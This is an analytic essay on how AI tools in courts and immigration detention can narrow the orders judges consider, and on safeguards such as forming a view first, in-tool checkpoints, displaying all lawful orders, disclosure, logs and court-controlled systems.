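The gain in speed looks too large. If only the trained judges worked faster, each would have had to resolve about 32 per cent more cases (6.3 ÷ 0.20), with a tool they opened about 60 times in 40 weeks. The data also have problems, since the study's summary table gives the "share" of trained judges an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, and a true share can't exceed 1. Because the judges had volunteered, districts with many early participants may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

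Even an accurate figure for how quickly judges resolve cases would not show whether they considered fewer options. A judge who detains every burglary defendant after reading a summary resolves cases at least as quickly as one who weighs all five orders. Appeals would not show this either. If an automated assistant led judges to order electronic monitoring instead of supervised release, both orders would be lawful, and appeals might fall because the written reasons were more convincing.

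The same problem affects the study's measure of quality. A language model compared opinions each judge wrote before and after the course. It preferred the later ones 59 per cent of the time for judges with targeted training, against 42 per cent in the control group, though under a stricter statistical test the difference could have been due to chance. The model rated clarity, facts and legal reasoning, so a polished argument that omits four of the five orders could score very well.

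To detect narrowing, researchers would have to compare the orders themselves in similar cases. One simple measure is the effective number of orders,

*N* = 1 ÷ (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + *p*₄² + *p*₅²),

where each *p* is the share of cases that end in one of the five orders. If judges use all five equally often, *N* is 5. If 60 per cent of cases end in monitoring and 40 per cent in supervised release, *N* is 1.9. A fall in *N* would not prove harm, because judges may have become more consistent for good reasons. But it would show a change that resolution and appeal rates miss.

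### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Judges who form a view before consulting AI have no AI proposal to anchor them. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), a Louisiana appeals judge's guide for colleagues, describes a process that begins without generative AI. The judge and staff first read the briefs and record, do some research and settle the direction of the review. They then ask the AI for a neutral memo without conclusions.

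In *The Order of Work*, Schlegel proposes building this sequence into court software. The AI tools would stay locked until a reviewer certified an initial analysis, and the drafting tools would open only after the judge had reviewed the record and set a direction. These locks are meant to counter the influence of recommendations and discretion flattening. But the reviewer could be a law clerk or a member of the court's central staff, so the judge might still first learn about the case from an AI memo. The software also can't verify that the reviewer read anything before certifying.

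Experiments on other people only partly support the idea of judging before seeing the AI's advice. In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, members of the public rated a defendant's likely guilt. Of those who gave their rating before seeing a wrong AI assessment, 66 per cent were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who gave it afterwards. The gap shows how much wrong advice can reduce accuracy, but not whether judging first makes people less likely to be misled once they see the advice.

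When the participants who had judged first gave a final answer after seeing the AI's wrong assessment, their accuracy fell to 43 per cent. The other group scored 34 per cent when responding to the same assessment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 74 who had judged first, only 10 adopted the AI's answer, while 32 gave the right answer and 32 chose "medium", the compromise between the two.

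Experts may have the opposite problem. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 conditions in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings along with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those eight then changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5 per cent of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

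Deciding first made the radiologists less likely to accept the AI's findings, whether those findings were right or wrong. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90 per cent for those who decided first and 91 per cent for the others, while the AI alone scored 94 per cent. Those who decided first did not take noticeably longer, but they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

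Judges are experts too, so they may hold on to a first view in the same way. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives some support for this in an exploratory analysis of 27 people, where those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. A bail judge who writes down "detention" before opening a memo that leans towards monitoring may be less swayed by it, but may also miss a good argument for monitoring. Asking the judge to write down every lawful order instead, with the best reason for each, might avoid that early commitment. These experiments did not test this, since they asked people for their answer and not for the alternatives.

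The order of reading may matter for summaries as well. *First Impressions* (2026) studied AI summaries of customer reviews. People agreed with the summary more when they saw it before the reviews, and those who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. Customer reviews are very different from an asylum interview, but the result supports asking officials to read the transcript before the summary. The drawback is that agencies buy these tools so that officials can spend less time reading.

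### Checkpoints inside the tool

A tool could also interrupt a judge's work at important moments. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Invisible Judgments*, argues that every ruling rests on dozens of "micro-judgments", such as which filing to read first, that judges themselves rarely notice. Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, suggests several checkpoints:

- The judge frames the issue before the tool offers anything, then sees that framing next to the parties' versions.
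- The tool records the judge's tentative view after a first reading and shows it again later.
- The tool looks for patterns in the judge's earlier decisions, such as inconsistent reasoning in similar cases.
- The tool lists facts that the judge seems to be assuming and checks whether the record supports them.

These checkpoints mainly address framing and anchoring, though the last could also expose a gap in a summary. If the bail judge assumes that the defendant had no excuse for missing court, the tool could find the hospital record. The check on earlier decisions could show that the judge has not ordered monitoring in two years. None of the checkpoints would help if the court's software could not register a monitoring order.

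Comparing framings looks the most promising, because the briefs give the judge something other than their own thinking to compare with. The recorded first view is harder to use. Dominguez Braswell asks whether a final analysis that matches it exactly reflects confidence or untested bias. If judges revise as rarely as the radiologists did, the final analysis will match the first view in nearly every case, so the judge will learn very little from a match.

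The design is untested, and Dominguez Braswell says courts should validate it. She already uses standing instructions to make an assistant pause and ask questions, but finds they work inconsistently. She also warns that a bad checkpoint could reinforce a judge's first instinct or give false comfort, and that a record of a judge's instincts needs at least as much protection as a draft opinion. If interruptions are frequent, judges could also start dismissing them without thinking.

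### Showing or arguing for every lawful order

The most direct way to address option removal is to require software to display every lawful order and make each equally easy to select. The bail judge's screen would show all five orders, with a free-text box for unusual conditions such as check-ins at a dialysis clinic. This requirement would fully fix a hard removal, because the judge could again enter the missing order. Somebody would have to update the list whenever the law changed.

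A permanent button might do less against a soft removal. ICE's New York officers rarely chose release or bond even after the settlement required an instruction that both were always available. The button would be a stronger reminder than that instruction, but it would not change what a supervisor wanted.

Any list of options also influences the judge's choice. For example, adding detention to a screen can make monitoring look moderate. Listing the possible court orders from least to most restrictive would at least fit the federal rule that judges must start from the mildest sufficient conditions. The display rule should apply only to the choice of which order to issue. For questions with a known right answer, such as whether the defendant has missed court before, the prediction-set experiments suggest that a shorter list can reduce mistakes.

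An AI assistant could go further and argue for several orders. After the neutral memo, Schlegel asks the assistant for the strongest argument for the trial court's ruling, the best counterargument, and any facts that one party emphasises and the other ignores. Two opposing arguments cover most of what an appeal court needs if its main choice is to affirm or reverse. But at a bail hearing, the prosecutor may ask for detention and the defence for release on a promise to return, so nobody argues for the three orders in between. The assistant would need to make a case for each of the five. The judge would then have more to read, and fluent arguments could make a poor option look as reasonable as a good one.

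Researchers have begun to study advice from several AI systems at once. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile, saw predictions and explanations from one or more AI advisers, and then decided again. Part of the study is about pressure to conform, which could be a problem in court if several memos from the same model favoured one order and looked like independent opinions. But participants made only yes-or-no predictions, so the study can't show whether a judge given arguments for five orders would consider all of them.

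An assistant could also show what a recommendation depends on instead of making one. In the earlier example, monitoring was better than supervised release only if the judge thought that reducing risk by one percentage point was worth more than 0.4 units of burden. The assistant could state that threshold and let the judge decide. However, the threshold depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates. If monitoring reduced the risk of a missed hearing from 15 to 12 per cent, instead of to 10, the threshold would rise to 0.67 units. This kind of display has not been tested on judges.

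### Transparency of options

In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter (2022) argues that AI can increase the "transparency of options", so that citizens and lawmakers can see what else the courts could have done. His premise is that democracy requires citizens to judge public institutions on relevant information. If citizens can't see the alternatives, they may not know that an unpopular decision was the best one available, or that a decision that sounds good had much better alternatives.

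Winter's example is the New York bail research, in which a predictive model could reduce jailing without increasing crime, or reduce missed hearings and rearrests by 14.4 to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. Lawmakers could see such trade-offs before choosing a policy. Winter thinks seeing them may matter more to democracy than having a human explain each judgment, because judges' explanations can hide their real reasons.

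A cut-off can hide policy choices. Kentucky's law, for example, recommended lenient bail far more often than judges had been granting it. A table showing the likely results of several cut-offs would have made that choice clearer. But such tables cover only what somebody has measured, so they may include rearrests and jail places but leave out lost jobs or the burden of wearing a monitor.

Showing lawmakers their options more clearly could leave judges with fewer. Once a legislature has chosen the balance it prefers between jailing and crime, it has a reason to make judges follow the cut-off that produces that balance. This may be more democratic than letting each judge set the balance, but it takes that choice away from them. Winter separately warns that giving more power to advanced AI may threaten judicial independence.

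### Disclosure to the parties

Disclosure helps mainly against a tool's poor selection of material, because the parties can often spot what a summary omits. They need to see the summary itself to do this, not just a general notice that the court uses AI. For a risk tool, they would need to see the recommendation, the cut-off behind it and the orders the tool can recommend.

The presentence report is a useful model because the parties receive it in advance and can object to it. Its use shows that this procedure can work, but not how often people would notice an omission in an AI summary. A lawyer with five minutes to prepare might miss one, and so might an asylum seeker reading in a second language.

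Judges could fairly object that disclosure would expose their deliberations. A question such as "Is there any evidence that he was in hospital?" reveals what the judge was worried about. One answer is to disclose the standard summaries and recommendations that the system produces in every case, but keep the judge's own questions private because they are more like a conversation with a clerk.

### Logs and notice of changes

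ICE did not announce that its tool had stopped recommending release. A public notice rule would require an agency to publish the old and new lists of options, the date of the change and the results of running both versions of the tool on the same past cases. For ICE, that test would probably have shown a clear shift towards detention. Researchers also need the date to measure the effect of a change. They could measure it more reliably if a court first introduced the change in randomly chosen courtrooms.

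An update can change which orders an AI assistant tends to draft, even if every menu stays the same. To detect this, a court could keep 200 invented case files and have the assistant draft an order for each before and after every update. If the number of drafts proposing supervised release fell from 60 to 20, the court could investigate before judges used the new version.

Courts could use logs to see what happened in real cases. A useful log would record the software version, the orders on the screen, the passages the system retrieved, any recommendation and the judge's final order. JudgeGPT shows that a judiciary can collect and learn from detailed records of use, which revealed how often judges asked for a ruling. Such logs are also sensitive. If court managers could read every question, judges might avoid unusual options for the same reason they might avoid deviation alerts. A court could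 reduce that risk by publishing totals and restricting access to individual conversations. Somebody would still have to examine the logs to find any narrowing of options, and by then it would already have affected people.

### Systems that courts control

A court that buys an ordinary commercial assistant may have little power to demand any of this. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) argue that judges now have only unsatisfactory AI options, and propose that the judiciary run a secure sandbox for testing the most advanced models. A court with its own system could also decide which orders the system displays, what it logs and when it changes.

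Although JudgeGPT's developers worked with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, judges could not see or edit the standing instructions that the model received with every question. One instruction was to cite only cases that the system had supplied. This helps to prevent invented precedents, but it also discourages the model from citing real ones that the search missed. The search ranked passages by keywords, so it could easily miss a relevant judgment that used different words. The study prints the instructions in full, and a court could just as easily show them to every judge.

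ICE also controlled its own tool, so it could remove release as an option without anyone else's approval. A judiciary under pressure to clear cases or detain more people could do the same. Court control would better protect the range of options if removing one required approval from people who don't benefit from a shorter list, such as a rules committee that includes defence lawyers. Binding court rules could require that approval, though its value would depend on whether the committee was willing to refuse.
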